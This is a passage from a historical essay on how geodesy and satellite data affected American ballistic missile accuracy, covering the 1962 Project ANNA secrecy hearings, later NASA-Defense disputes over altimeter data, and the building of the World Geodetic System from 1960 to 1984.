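| Minuteman 2, 1965 | 2,800 | 840 | 2,970 |
| Minuteman 2, 1975 | 2,200 | 660 | 2,420 |
| Minuteman 3, 1975 | 1,000–1,400 | 300–420 | 1,410–1,720 |
| Minuteman 3, projected | 600–800 | 180–240 | 1,170–1,280 |
| Titan 2, 1975 | 4,300 | 1,290 | 4,410 |

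The ranges for the Minuteman 3 of 1975 reflect two values that Builder and colleagues give in different parts of their report. The last column shows what would have happened if geodesy had not improved over these years. It is not a record of what the missiles could do, because geodesy did improve and the published CEPs may already include some geodetic error. A geodetic error of 1,000 feet would have made up 4 per cent of the squared total for the first Minuteman, between a third and a half for the Minuteman 3 of 1975, and almost three-quarters with the projected CEP of 600 feet. Further improvements to the instruments would therefore have achieved less and less.

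The effect of a geodetic error depended on the missile's guidance, not on the date. Titan 2, an older and heavier missile still in service in 1975, had a CEP of 4,300 feet, so a geodetic error of 1,000 feet barely affected its accuracy.

The satellite results of 1958 and 1959 corrected two errors that mattered more as missiles became more accurate. Ignoring the third harmonic could cause a miss of up to about 330 feet, which was a fifth of the threshold for the first Minuteman but slightly above the lower threshold for Minuteman 3. Using the old value for the Earth's flattening could cause a miss of 1,200 feet, enough to ruin the accuracy of Minuteman 3. By the time of that missile, when the corrections became useful for aiming, both had been in the open literature for some fifteen years. No competent planner in any country would have left them out, so they no longer gave anybody an advantage.

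The Air Force also had to locate more targets. The first Minuteman could store a single target. Minuteman 2 stored eight and let planners choose among a hundred options for a war plan. Minuteman 3 carried three warheads, each with its own aim point, and stored three sets of targets. Each new aim point needed coordinates on the same world datum as the silo, and the missile's own scatter was no longer large enough to mask an error in those coordinates.

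### Instruments, maps and the purpose of accuracy

In *Inventing Accuracy*, Donald MacKenzie argues that missile accuracy improved because particular groups pursued it, not because technology naturally progresses. Engineers at Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted to build ever better gyroscopes, and the Air Force wanted to be able to destroy hardened military targets. Together they kept the work going for decades. A force meant only to threaten cities in retaliation would not have needed such precision.

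The CIA also observed in 1957 that geodetic errors hardly mattered for a warhead with a destructive radius of several miles. The maps of 1957 were adequate for a planner who meant to destroy a city. Geodesy gained military value when the Air Force decided to aim at other missiles. This limits how much military value anyone can attribute to the published science, because the same coefficient could have almost no value or a good deal, depending on the war plan.

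Cloud faults MacKenzie's book for concentrating on instruments and calls the geodetic half of the story "unexamined". For the early years, MacKenzie's emphasis seems right. Removing a geodetic error of 1,000 feet from the first Minuteman would have reduced its total error only from 5,100 feet to 5,000. Its successor's total error was 2,800 feet, so most of the improvement must have come from the missile itself.

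Cloud has a better case for the later missiles, and for targets whose position was unknown. In 1959 the Air Force had no reliable figure for a fifth of Soviet-bloc targets, and no gyroscope could help with those. But Cloud's word "unexamined" is too strong. MacKenzie includes gravity models among the components of accurate guidance. His chapter on the Navy's missiles also covers gravity mapping and Geosat, a 1980s Navy satellite that measured the height of the sea surface, from which geodesists can calculate gravity. He largely leaves out the location of the targets.

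MacKenzie also argues that engineers construct a CEP from test ranges, radio data sent back by the missile, and models, rather than observe it directly, and that each of these involves assumptions that others can dispute. On the Ascension flights, engineers likewise inferred a geodetic error from the part of the miss they could not otherwise explain, so the inference depended on what they believed about every other component.

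### Gravity as a remaining source of error

Better gyroscopes and accelerometers cannot remove the geophysical error, because an inertial system cannot measure gravity. An accelerometer measures how hard the missile pushes on a small mass inside it. In free fall, the missile and the mass fall together, so the instrument reads zero however strong gravity is. The guidance computer has to take gravity from a stored model, and any error in the model causes an error in the calculated path. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *The Accuracy of Hypersonic Weapons*, still lists gravity anomalies among the things that send a missile off course, and notes that missiles can correct their course by sighting stars, terrain or navigation satellites.

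*Emerging Accuracy of Ballistic Missile Guidance Systems* (Arthur and Kemp, 2025) estimates how much each source of error contributes to the final miss at intercontinental range. Arthur and Kemp simulate complete flights with gravity anomalies, atmospheric effects and instrument errors, repeating the simulations many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain quantities. They cover different trajectories, and warheads that can manoeuvre during re-entry as well as those that cannot. The Air Force's 1959 square-root calculation combined all the missile's errors into one number and all the map's errors into another. It was also secret, whereas Arthur and Kemp published their analysis in an academic journal.

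They also consider adding satellite navigation to the inertial system. A fix during flight gives the missile's true position, so the computer can correct the position error gravity has caused up to that point without a perfect gravity model. Geodesy still has to supply the target's coordinates.

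## Project ANNA and the dispute over classifying geodetic data, 1960 to 1962

Geodesists learned a great deal from Vanguard 1 and the Transit satellites, but none of these satellites carried a set of instruments designed for geodesy. In August 1960 the US armed services, with informal help from NASA staff, planned one that would. They named it ANNA, after the Army, the Navy, NASA and the Air Force. The Defense Department classified the project before construction began, and NASA stayed out. In April 1962 the department reversed its decision, and in May a House subcommittee under Joseph Karth of Minnesota spent three days asking officials to explain both decisions. Their testimony is in the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Project ANNA* (1962). The main questions were whether the satellite's measurements would help an enemy aim missiles and whether secrecy was worth the harm to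 the science.

### From a civilian satellite to a military one

The idea for a geodetic satellite came from civilians. In December 1957 a group of American geodesists formed a committee on the uses of satellites, and by the following September it had recommended building one for geodesy. The satellite would be small but heavy enough that air drag had little effect on it, and it would carry a flashing light that cameras could photograph against the stars. Such a light was too heavy for the Vanguard satellites. NASA included a geodetic satellite in the budget it presented to Congress in April 1959, spent most of that year on preliminary studies, and then asked for proposals to build it.

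In mid-1960 the Defense Department recommended that the satellite's data be secret. Homer Newell, who ran NASA's space science programme, chaired the joint panel of four members from each side that reviewed the recommendation. He told Karth's subcommittee that the NASA members had not thought secrecy was fully justified, but had not felt able to judge the military's needs and had agreed not to press the point. The panel confirmed the recommendation in August. NASA, whose charter was for the peaceful exploration of space, cancelled its own satellite and gave its work on the flashing light to ANNA.

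On 26 September 1960 the board that coordinated the two agencies' space programmes agreed that NASA would receive precise orbital data "on a classified basis", according to minutes printed by the House Committee on Science and Astronautics. NASA would analyse the data to determine such things as the size, shape and tides of the Earth, and publish those results in scientific journals.

The department therefore wanted to protect the measurements from which NASA would calculate the shape of the Earth, not the shape itself. But scientists without a security clearance could not check NASA's calculation or combine the measurements with their own. NASA looked for an unclassified way for foreign scientists to take part but found none.

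On 14 November the department announced that the Army, Navy, NASA and Air Force were jointly building a geodetic satellite. This seems to conflict with the testimony of Lieutenant Commander Mark Macomber, the naval officer in charge of ANNA, who said NASA had never committed itself to the project. He dated the plan to August 1960, its approval to December and the start of joint work to January 1961. The announcement came seven weeks after NASA had agreed to drop its own satellite and, by Macomber's dates, a few weeks before ANNA was approved. It probably described the partnership the services were still hoping for. NASA staff nevertheless continued to advise ANNA's working groups informally.

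Karth wanted to know who had decided to make an unclassified project secret. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, had taken office only in May 1961 and could not say for certain. He supposed that the project had first been planned as an open one and that some military officers had then become worried. He added that Defense Department projects "are born classified" and that someone has to act to release them. NASA had needed no such permission for its own satellite, so moving the project to the Defense Department made it secret by default.

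### Making a rival pay, and what America had promised

Newell later recalled that military officers thought such important data should stay secret, so that a potential enemy would have to make a similar effort to get them. This argument holds even if the enemy eventually succeeds, because it will have spent time and money that it could have used elsewhere.

ANNA's budget gives a rough idea of how much secrecy could cost the Soviet Union. Macomber put the first launch at about $4.5 million and the approved programme, including ground stations and analysis, at about $12 million. A full set of six satellites would cost $45 million to $70 million, depending on the rockets. The Soviet Union already had rockets that could launch such satellites, so secrecy could force it to spend a similar amount and delay it by some years, but could not prevent it from obtaining the knowledge.

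The United States had also made promises that limited what it could withhold. While the terms for ANNA were under discussion, Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, asked the National Academy of Sciences what the country had promised to publish from the satellites of the International Geophysical Year. The three-centimetre stack of papers he received showed a general international understanding that the United States would publish geodetically useful data from those satellites, along with the precise locations of the tracking stations.

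The understanding covered the satellites of 1957 and 1958, so it did not oblige anyone to publish ANNA's data. But the part about tracking stations was still important, because anyone with the precise positions of stations on different continents and good observations of the same satellite can begin to work out how the continents' datums fit together. The secrecy around ANNA was partly meant to protect that information.

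### A light, a radio ruler and a steady tone

ANNA weighed about 355 pounds (160 kilograms) and carried three measuring systems, one from each armed service. Brown gave these estimates of their accuracy:

| System | Service | What it measured | Expected error in position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing light | Air Force | direction | 10–30 metres |
| SECOR | Army | distance | 10–30 metres |
| Doppler transmitters | Navy | rate of change of distance | 15–50 metres |

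The light flashed five times, 5.6 seconds apart. A camera on the ground photographed the flashes against stars of known direction, which gave the satellite's direction to about two seconds of arc. SECOR sent a radio signal to the satellite and back, and calculated the distance from the change in the signal's phase. The Doppler system worked like Transit's but was five to ten times more precise, measuring speeds to one or two centimetres a second.

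Surveyors could use the flashes in two ways. In Macomber's example of the first, the satellite flashes over the Atlantic, and two stations on the American coast photograph it. The stations' positions relative to each other are known, so the point where their lines of sight cross gives the satellite's position. If a camera on Bermuda photographs the same flashes, the lines from the satellite to that camera fix Bermuda's position relative to the American survey. This is ordinary triangulation with one corner in space, and it requires no knowledge of gravity.

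The second method could reach Australia, where observers cannot see the same flash as observers in the United States. Observers in the United States determine the orbit, calculate where the satellite will be when it passes over Australia, and compare that with the position a camera there records. As with Transit, the analysts had to correct the gravity model and the station positions together.

The systems also had different weaknesses. The Doppler shift provides little information when a satellite is directly overhead and the shift passes through zero. A camera works best at that moment because the atmosphere bends the light least. Macomber planned to spend the first three months after launch comparing the three systems with one another and with ground surveys, to find any consistent error in the instruments or the calculations.

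ANNA's owners could also control which countries photographed its light by choosing when it flashed. An ordinary satellite is visible to anyone beneath it at dusk or dawn, when it is in sunlight and the ground is dark. ANNA's light came on about twenty times a day, only at times that engineers had loaded into the satellite's memory as it passed over the Washington area.

### The decision to declassify

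The department declassified ANNA on 27 April 1962, during a Washington meeting of COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research. Newell later recalled that Karth's hearings had forced a settlement of the dispute, but they did not open until 14 May. The prospect of hearings may have helped, since Karth said his subcommittee had decided before the declassification to investigate.

Other pressure had been building for months. The Academy of Sciences had taken its complaints to Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser. *NASA's Secret Relationships* (David, 2015), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, includes a confidential letter about ANNA from Brown to Wiesner dated 23 December 1961, so the question had reached the White House four months before the change. In March 1962 the physicist James Van Allen complained to Karth's parent committee about the lack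 of a geodetic satellite. Fred Whipple, director of the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory, had also raised the matter with the committee, and Karth considered him the person most responsible for the declassification.

Brown did not mention any of this when he testified. He said the department had to ask whether releasing the information would appreciably improve a potential enemy's ability to fight the United States, and had concluded that it would not. Under this test, data with military uses could still be open, and Brown said plainly that ANNA's data had such uses.

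He gave several reasons. Much good geodetic information was already public, and the people who had calculated it believed it was accurate enough for almost all military purposes. Geodetic error did not limit the accuracy of the missiles that existed or were under consideration. An enemy could also learn from other countries' satellites, as the Americans had learned from Sputnik 2. Finally, geodesy supplies only a grid, and an attacker still needs a map to locate a city or missile base on it.

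The Air Force's own rule from 1959, which combines a missile's scatter with the geodetic error, supports him for the missiles of the time. Macomber estimated the existing error in a distant station's position at 500 to 1,000 feet, though he warned that the figure meant little for parts of the world without data. He expected ANNA to reduce the error to 100 feet. For a missile with a CEP of 5,000 feet, like the first Minuteman, reducing the geodetic error from 1,000 feet to 100 would lower the total error by only 2 per cent. The reduction would be 6 per cent for a CEP of 2,800 feet and 29 per cent for a CEP of 1,000 feet.

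Bob Casey, a congressman from Texas, asked about future missiles with "limited power, but high accuracy", which would need better geodesy than the missiles of 1962. Brown agreed that this was possible and that ANNA would improve geodetic accuracy. He thought refinements of unclassified programmes could probably meet such needs, and offered to say more in private.

In the open hearings, Representative Casey argued for keeping some of the data secret, although the Pentagon's chief scientist wanted to release them. Casey recalled that when the government wanted to use a great scientific breakthrough, presumably nuclear fission, it had to collect the information from public libraries. He asked for a closed session in which someone would explain "in classified language" why the project should be unclassified.

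Each was right about a different period, since better geodesy would have done little for the missiles of 1962 but mattered a good deal to the Minuteman 3 of the 1970s. Brown's test considered the data's value for current weapons and those already foreseen, but published measurements would remain available for later ones.

His point about maps was also weaker than it sounds, because it was less reassuring about American targets than about Soviet ones. Karth observed that most possible targets in America were already well known and well mapped. A Soviet planner could therefore easily place an American city on the American datum, but he might lack an accurate tie between that datum and his own. A geodetic satellite could supply that tie.

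### What scientists wanted from an open project

Admiral Arnold Karo directed the Coast and Geodetic Survey, the civilian agency legally responsible for American geodesy. He had opposed the classification but offered the project his agency's help. He argued that measuring the whole Earth required the cooperation of people all over it, and that secrecy limited the number of scientists who could suggest improvements to the satellite and its observing programme. He noted that he was judging as a civilian scientist and was not responsible for the military side.

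John Nicolaides, who had helped start ANNA while working for the Navy, made a similar case for NASA. He said a worldwide survey needed evenly spread stations and the best analysts of any nationality. Foreign observatories would use their own money and equipment, so the United States would gain a great deal of skilled work very cheaply. Britain, Greece and India had already shown interest, and a COSPAR working group welcomed the American offer.

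Outside analysts could also catch mistakes, and gravity data are especially prone to errors that the people who make them will not notice. Macomber explained that a gravity model fitted to one satellite might describe that satellite's orbit perfectly and be completely wrong for a satellite at another inclination. The witnesses therefore wanted about six satellites instead of one. The same risk was a reason to let other groups test the model against satellites they chose themselves, which they could not do if the measurements were secret.

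Whipple provided the best evidence that secrecy was achieving little. His observatory ran twelve large tracking cameras around the world. He told an open hearing that his staff had used about 2,000 observations of ordinary satellites to fix each camera's position to within about 20 metres in each coordinate, or roughly 100 feet in all. Macomber hoped to get the same accuracy from ANNA.

His figure calls for some caution because it was an internal error, a measure of how well the observations agreed with one another, and other early satellite results had carried error estimates that turned out too small. Whipple also said that his cameras could photograph ordinary satellites only at twilight, and therefore on only two sections of each orbit. A flashing satellite would be visible all night. He thought 30 feet was attainable even with ordinary satellites, but that ANNA would achieve it much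 sooner and for many more stations.

NASA set conditions in its offer to foreign observatories, which the House Committee on Science and Astronautics printed in full. An observatory had to have a sufficiently sensitive camera, be able to measure directions to two seconds of arc, give the position of its telescope on its country's datum, and supply its results for publication within six months. Observatories that wanted NASA to schedule flashes for them also had to be ready to observe on up to 20 nights a month.

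The Air Force had kept Soviet place names out of the Ohio State contract partly to obtain foreign gravity readings. With ANNA, the government got foreign observations by making the data public. It could insist on a fair exchange because it controlled the satellite's flashing light.

The exchange was not fully enforceable, however. NASA also promised to send the satellite's orbit and flash times to an international warning network, so observers who did not meet the conditions could use them without giving any data back. In principle, a Soviet observatory could photograph a flash scheduled for another country and, once NASA had published the American results, work out its own position relative to the United States. The CIA's more alarming estimates of Soviet accuracy in 1957 had depended on such a connection between the two countries' surveys. The United States could not locate Soviet sites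 this way because it could not put a camera in the Soviet Union. Macomber said that ANNA could establish control points only "in any territory we can occupy".

The subcommittee did not pursue this in open session. William Randall of Missouri came closest when he remarked that Nicolaides had not mentioned Russia. Nicolaides replied that he did not know what the Russians would do, but that the chairman of the COSPAR committee that had praised the American plan was a Soviet delegate.

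### Did secrecy delay the satellite?

Whipple complained of six years of "indecision and incoherent leadership". He said he was criticising the organisations, not the people, and that much planning had been lost when the work moved from NASA to the Defense Department. The subcommittee's counsel quoted Van Allen as calling the slow progress almost a national dereliction.

Macomber said the classification had not slowed ANNA's construction at all. The difficulty was keeping the light, which briefly discharged about a million watts, from disturbing the radios or scrambling the memory that controlled the flashes. Nicolaides also thought the country had lost no time, since ANNA used proven equipment for everything except the light. Both men were defending their own project, but nobody at the hearings could show that NASA's satellite would have flown sooner. Secrecy more clearly delayed the foreign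 stations, which had less than two weeks to prepare between the declassification and the first launch attempt.

That attempt, on 10 May 1962, failed. A relay in the first stage of the Thor-Able Star rocket apparently did not close, so the second stage neither separated nor ignited, and the satellite never reached orbit. Karth had heard that only two of the rocket's eight launches had succeeded, and Macomber did not dispute the figure.

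The Navy had a second satellite ready, but the department had authorised only those two launches. Brown wanted to wait for one to succeed before planning more. Newell, Nicolaides and Whipple wanted to begin a longer programme at once. Whipple pointed out that if the second satellite also failed, there would be no replacement. They also disagreed about who should run a longer programme, and Nicolaides admitted that NASA had no money for it.

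The second satellite, ANNA 1B, reached orbit later in 1962 and supplied some of the data that the Minuteman programme received in 1965.

### Separate rules for NASA and Defense

The witnesses had left open what would happen to later data. In the settlement that followed, NASA ran its own geodetic programme and published the results, while the Defense Department ran a separate one and decided for itself what to do with the data. The two would cooperate where it suited both, as they had on ANNA. NASA, Defense and the Department of Commerce, which oversaw the Coast and Geodetic Survey, set up a Geodetic Satellite Policy Board to coordinate the work. Newell was probably referring to this wider settlement when he credited the hearings. Karth had ended NASA's testimony by urging the agency to reach an agreement with Defense and report back on its progress.

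NASA had gained the right to publish its own measurements, but not a right to the military's. David writes that in 1964 NASA and the military set up the National Geodetic Satellite Program, which launched five satellites in the next four years for both public science and military use. Their orbits were chosen partly at the request of the Navy, which wanted the best data for improving the accuracy of its submarine missiles.

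The department also collected geodetic data with its own satellites, including the CORONA spy satellites and the Army's SECOR satellites. It mostly refused to give NASA the raw data from these, and it withheld processed results if they were more accurate than anyone could derive from the joint programme alone. Under this rule, the department had less reason to keep its results secret as the joint programme's data improved, but civilian scientists always had less accurate results than the military.

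NASA objected. In November 1968 Paul Nitze, the deputy secretary of defense, described the quarrel to President Johnson and suggested ways to ease it. David found no evidence that anyone acted on his suggestions.

The next dispute was over data from GEOS-3, a satellite NASA was about to launch in April 1975. Its radar altimeter would map gravity by measuring the height of the sea surface. The US Navy wanted the data for its submarine missiles. The department feared that the Soviet navy would use the data the same way, so it asked NASA to encrypt it, collect less over certain waters, or postpone the launch.

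NASA rejected all three requests but agreed to restrict the release of data from the areas where Soviet missile submarines operated. The choice of areas made technical sense because a submarine may launch from anywhere in its patrol area, so its navy needs a gravity map of the whole area to calculate the deflection of the vertical. NASA still collected the data and could publish the rest, but the restriction went further than the settlement of the 1960s because it applied to measurements that a civilian agency had made with its own satellite.

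The department also wanted NASA to encrypt the data from SEASAT-A, a planned satellite with a better altimeter, so that only the department could use them. In 1976 NASA offered to change the orbit to make the data less useful for missiles. The department refused because the original orbit was the best one for improving the accuracy of the Navy's missiles.

The argument ended after Jimmy Carter became president and appointed Harold Brown secretary of defense. The department's new civilian leaders concluded that the altimeter data would not help the Soviet Union, and in May 1977 Carter ordered the open release of all the data from the GEOS-3 and SEASAT-A altimeters. Two years earlier, their predecessors had asked for a delay to the GEOS-3 launch because they considered its data sensitive, even though it was less accurate than SEASAT-A's. David does not explain in his commentary how the new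 officials reached their view. They may have had a better technical analysis or weighed the same facts differently. Carter's order applied only to the altimeter data and did not cover the geodetic data from the department's own satellites.

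## How open and secret data were joined in the World Geodetic System

After the dispute over Project ANNA, the Defense Department kept control of its own geodetic data and could also use everything that civilian scientists published. It combined both sets of data in the World Geodetic System (WGS), a worldwide datum and gravity model. It issued four versions, named for the years 1960, 1966, 1972 and 1984.

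### How a worldwide datum is built

The centre of a national datum's ellipsoid usually lies a few hundred metres from the centre of the Earth. To move a position from such a datum to a worldwide one, geodesists express it as three distances *X*, *Y* and *Z* from the ellipsoid's centre and add a fixed shift to each:

*X*(world) = *X*(local) + Δ*X*

and likewise for *Y* and *Z*. Three numbers can therefore move a whole continent's surveys onto the world datum. Any station with coordinates in both systems gives an estimate of them. The world coordinates have to come from measurements that refer to the Earth's centre of mass, which means either gravity readings combined by Stokes's formula or satellite orbits.

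The measurements never agree exactly, so geodesists combine them by least squares. They look for the values that make the sum

Σ (observed − computed)² / σ²

as small as possible, where σ is the expected error of each measurement. Suppose satellite tracking puts a station 100 metres east of a mark, with an expected error of 2 metres, and a ground survey puts it 106 metres east, with an expected error of 4. Each measurement gives what geodesists call a normal equation for the true distance *x*:

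*x*/4 = 100/4

*x*/16 = 106/16

Adding the two equations gives *x* = 101.2 metres. This is closer to the better measurement, and its expected error of 1.8 metres is smaller than that of either measurement alone.

A world system has hundreds of unknowns, including the coordinates of tracking stations and the coefficients of the gravity field. Each set of data gives a large table of equations, and geodesists combine the sets by adding their tables together. An organisation can therefore contribute its equations without handing over the observations behind them, which is useful when some contributors keep their data secret.

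### The Army, the Air Force and WGS 60

The Air Force already used its own world system in the target data sheets it began issuing in 1957. The Army finished another in 1959, according to a chronology by Cloud. *Political Geodesy* (2002), by the historian Deborah Warner, is about the rivalry between the two services.

The Army and the Air Force both compared two maps of the geoid. Surveyors can build one from star sights by adding up the deflections of the vertical from station to station, which gives the geoid's height above the national ellipsoid. The other uses Stokes's formula, which gives the geoid's height above an ellipsoid centred on the Earth. The mismatch between the maps shows how far the national ellipsoid is off centre. As NOAA's *The World Geodetic System* explains, the Air Force averaged the mismatch at selected stations, while the Army found the position that gave the best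 fit over the whole map.

The two systems agreed "remarkably well" for North America, Europe and Japan, and the Defense Department merged them into WGS 60. The agreement showed that the calculations were sound, but it was weaker evidence that the data were accurate, because both services probably relied on many of the same star sights and gravity readings.

Invention & Technology's *Irene K. Fischer, Geodesist* describes Fischer as central to the development of the WGS. She had studied projective geometry in Vienna, fled the Nazis through Italy and Palestine, and taught mathematics in the United States before joining the Army Map Service. Most of her work was secret at the time, and historians have only recently recognised its importance. The magazine dates her interview for a junior post at the Map Service to 1962. This is probably an error for 1952, since the first WGS was two years old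 by 1962.

WGS 60 also drew on HIRAN, the radio system the Air Force used to measure distances across water. HIRAN was developed from SHORAN, which bomber crews had used in the Second World War to find targets through cloud. An aircraft flew across the line between two ground stations while its instruments recorded the distance to each. The sum of the two distances was smallest as the aircraft crossed the line, and that minimum, corrected for the aircraft's height, gave the distance between the stations. Because the method needed a ground station at each end of the line, the Air Force could not use it to measure distances into the Soviet Union.

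*The Department of Defense World Geodetic System 1972* (Seppelin, 1974) gives the equatorial radius in WGS 60 as 6,378,165 metres, with an uncertainty of 50 metres, and the flattening as 1/298.3, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the denominator. A 50-metre error in the radius would change the calculated distance between two sites 10,000 kilometres apart by about 80 metres.

The flattening was the only part of WGS 60 that came from satellite data. The rest came from gravity readings, star observations and radio surveys. The flattening was calculated from the drift of the orbital node of one satellite launched in 1958, almost certainly Vanguard 1. Scientists had published flattening values from that satellite within months of its launch, so this part of the military system was already public.

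### WGS 66 and the balloon satellites

In January 1966 the three services formed a committee to improve the system. By then they had large amounts of Doppler and camera data from satellites. These data gave a flattening of 1/298.25, with an uncertainty of 0.02, and Doppler data combined with star sights gave a radius of 6,378,145 metres, with an uncertainty of 20. The committee still based the gravity model on ground readings, averaged over five-degree squares. The model ran to degree 24, so it could describe features about 800 kilometres across.

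Another project measured the Earth by photographing satellites. Its main target was PAGEOS, a balloon 30 metres across that NASA launched in 1966. PAGEOS reflected sunlight and needed no flashing light or radio, so anyone beneath it with a suitable camera could photograph it.

When two stations photograph the balloon at the same moment, the background stars show its direction from each station, as they did for ANNA's flashes. The balloon and both stations lie in one plane, and the two directions determine the plane's tilt. A second pair of photographs, taken after the balloon has moved, determines another plane through the same stations. The two planes cross along the line between the stations, so together they give that line's direction in space. Surveyors could build a network around the world by repeating this from station to station.

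Seppelin reports that the network had 49 stations and used about 2,350 photographic plates. Two stations photographed the satellite at the same time on 856 occasions, three on 194 and four on 14. Photographs alone give the network's shape but not its size, because doubling every distance would leave all the directions unchanged. The WGS committee therefore included eight long lines that surveyors had measured on the ground with a geodimeter, which measures distance with light.

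### The combined solution of 1972

The committee began work on WGS 72 in 1970. It added together the equations from the Navy's Doppler stations, the camera network, the Army's SECOR satellites, the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory, gravity surveys and star sights. The National Ocean Survey, a civilian agency, supplied the equations for the camera network, and the Smithsonian supplied those it had used for its own Earth model.

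Doppler tracking of about 30,000 satellite passes contributed most, and the committee added about 500 passes recorded by cameras. Eighteen fixed stations received nearly 85 per cent of the Doppler data. Six vans with similar equipment collected the rest, stopping for six to twelve weeks at each of more than 120 places around the world. The equations had 822 unknowns: 479 gravity coefficients, three coordinates for each of 114 stations, and one number for how far the solid Earth yields to tides.

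Gravity surveys still had to supply the finer features of the field, but they were incomplete, especially in the southern hemisphere. The committee divided the globe into 410 blocks of equal area and had enough readings to calculate average gravity for only about 45 per cent of them. It estimated the rest from geology and geophysics.

A second difficulty was deciding how much weight to give each source. Least squares gives the best answer only if the expected errors are right, and some contributors had not supplied all the information needed to judge their errors. The committee tried different weights and tested each result, for instance by checking how well the gravity model predicted a real satellite's orbit. In these trials, the calculated positions of the Doppler stations shifted by 2.2 metres on average from those the Navy had calculated on its own. The shifts were 5.4 metres for stations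 in the camera network, 9 metres for the Smithsonian's and 10 metres for SECOR's. These figures measure how well the sources agreed, so they would not reveal errors common to all of them.

Seppelin described the data and methods at a conference in Canada in May 1974, so foreign geodesists could learn how the system worked. They could not get the gravity terms above degree 12, which were secret.

### WGS 84 and its open ellipsoid

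*World Geodetic System 1984* (Decker, 1986) lists much richer data for the next version, WGS 84. It used more than 1,500 Doppler stations, compared with fewer than 100 for WGS 72, as well as laser ranging and early data from the Global Positioning System (GPS). The Defense Department's gravity library held 11.7 million readings, and the radar altimeter on the SEASAT satellite had measured the height of the sea surface. The resulting gravity model had 32,755 coefficients and ran to degree 180, fine enough to show features about 110 kilometres across.

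Decker estimates an error of 2 metres in each coordinate at a Doppler station and 2 to 6 metres in the height of the geoid. Positions were less accurate at stations without Doppler measurements because they still contained the distortions of local surveys.

| Version | Equatorial radius (metres) | Reciprocal of the flattening | What satellites contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGS 60 | 6,378,165 ± 50 | 298.3 ± 0.1 | the flattening |
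| WGS 66 | 6,378,145 ± 20 | 298.25 ± 0.02 | the flattening and part of the data for the radius |
| WGS 72 | 6,378,135 | 298.26 | most of the data for positions and broad gravity |
| WGS 84 | 6,378,137 ± 2 | 298.257 | positions, broad gravity and sea-surface heights |

The 1984 value for the Earth's radius lies within the error range stated in 1960 and within the narrower range stated in 1966.

By 1984 the military was also relying on open science for the basic figure of the Earth. The Defense Mapping Agency adopted an ellipsoid almost identical to one that the International Union of Geodesy and Geophysics had published for general use. It also corrected the Navy's Doppler coordinates to fit international standards by moving their origin 4.5 metres along the Earth's axis, turning their zero meridian by 0.814 seconds of arc (about 25 metres at the equator) and reducing their scale slightly.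 The scale correction came from a comparison with distances that radio astronomers had measured between their telescopes.

Decker wrote that the gravity model was available to "qualified DoD requesters", and the agency classified the coefficients above degree 18. But SEASAT's altimeter data were open under President Carter's order, so foreign geodesists could work out much of the gravity field over the oceans. The secrecy must have been more effective over land, where it protected the department's own collection of readings.

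### Finding the targets

Planners can use a gravity model to calculate how a warhead will travel between two sets of coordinates, but not to find the coordinates of an undiscovered missile base. Suppose a missile has a CEP of 300 metres, the gravity model adds an error of 100 metres, and analysts know the target's position only to within 2 kilometres. By the Air Force's square-root rule, the total error is about 2,025 metres. Locating the target to within 100 metres would reduce the total to about 330 metres, whereas a perfect gravity model would reduce it by only about 2 metres.

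The surveys that the Hough Team captured in 1945 gave the Americans positions for older places in the Soviet Union, but could not show missile bases built afterwards. The United States found many of these with CORONA, a secret satellite programme that the CIA ran from 1958 to 1972. Its satellites photographed the ground and dropped the film to Earth in capsules.

To find a base's latitude and longitude from a satellite photograph, analysts had to know where the satellite was when it took the picture and which way the camera was pointing. Working out the satellite's position required tracking data and a gravity model. If two photographs taken from different places on the orbit showed the same building, the lines of sight crossed at the building, and analysts could calculate its position on the world datum.

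CORONA's main cameras made this harder. They swept a lens across a long strip of film while the satellite moved, which gave sharp pictures of a wide area but distorted their geometry. Later satellites also carried a second camera, whose pictures were less detailed but had more reliable geometry, and analysts used these as a framework for the sharper ones.

Cloud writes that CORONA supplied some of the data for WGS 72 and depended on WGS 72 to locate the sites in its photographs. The last CORONA mission flew in the year WGS 72 was finished, so earlier missions must have used earlier systems, and WGS 72 could have helped mainly with film already in the archive.

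The published gravity results were of some use here, because a more accurate orbit gives a more accurate position for the camera. But aiming American missiles also depended on the secret work of putting a camera in orbit over the Soviet Union and having people identify what it had photographed.

The photographs also had a peaceful use, because arms-control treaties relied on each side to check the other's missiles with its own reconnaissance. The coordinates of a Soviet silo were therefore useful to treaty inspectors as well as targeters. Cloud thinks these checks helped prevent the missiles from being used, though nobody can test that claim.

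### Cloud's "shuttered box"

Cloud argues that American geodesy and mapping worked like a box with shutters. The secret and open sides stayed formally separate, but people, money, ideas and equipment could pass between them when officials opened the shutters. Histories of technology often present secret programmes instead as "black boxes" that nobody outside can look into.

Frederick Doyle moved from open research to secret work. In 1953, at Ohio State, he openly predicted that calculations from aerial photographs might one day fix accurate positions anywhere in the world. After leaving the university in 1960, he became chief scientist of Autometric, a CIA contractor that worked on CORONA's mapping cameras. Students also moved from the university into government work. From 1959, the Air Force's chart centre in St. Louis sent people to Ohio State for intensive courses. They then went to work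 for federal agencies, some of them clandestine.

Secret methods could also reach the open literature. In 1972 an Army major, Alfred Devereaux, received a doctorate from Ohio State for a dissertation on a "hypothetical" arrangement of two cameras, which Cloud reads as a simplified version of the one on CORONA. The dissertation was open to the public, although the government did not declassify CORONA until 1995. Itek, which designed the CORONA cameras, had published articles about them in the early 1960s without mentioning satellites.

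Officials sometimes let civilians see secret material. In the mid-1960s Autometric assembled a huge picture of Africa from CORONA photographs on the floor of a secret warehouse in Maryland. Several dozen earth scientists received security clearances so that they could see it and judge how satellites could help their work. The US Geological Survey later used spy photographs in a secure building to revise its ordinary maps. The legends on those maps credited "aerial photography and other source data".

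These examples show that open and secret researchers stayed connected despite secrecy. The World Geodetic System is another example, because the Smithsonian and the National Ocean Survey contributed their equations to it and the military published its ellipsoid and datum shifts in return. Some of the same people did both kinds of research, so nobody can neatly divide the credit for missile accuracy between open and secret work.

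The two sides did not exchange data on equal terms. The military and the intelligence agencies decided when information could pass between them. NASA repeatedly failed to get the Defense Department's raw geodetic data, and people on the open side did not always know what their work was for. Cloud reports that researchers who helped develop a way of describing terrain for cruise missiles were told that it would guide lost airline pilots home. His evidence comes from exchanges that left records the government has since declassified. Requests that officials turned down are harder to find, so his account probably makes movement between the two sides look easier than it was.

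### GPS and the release of the data

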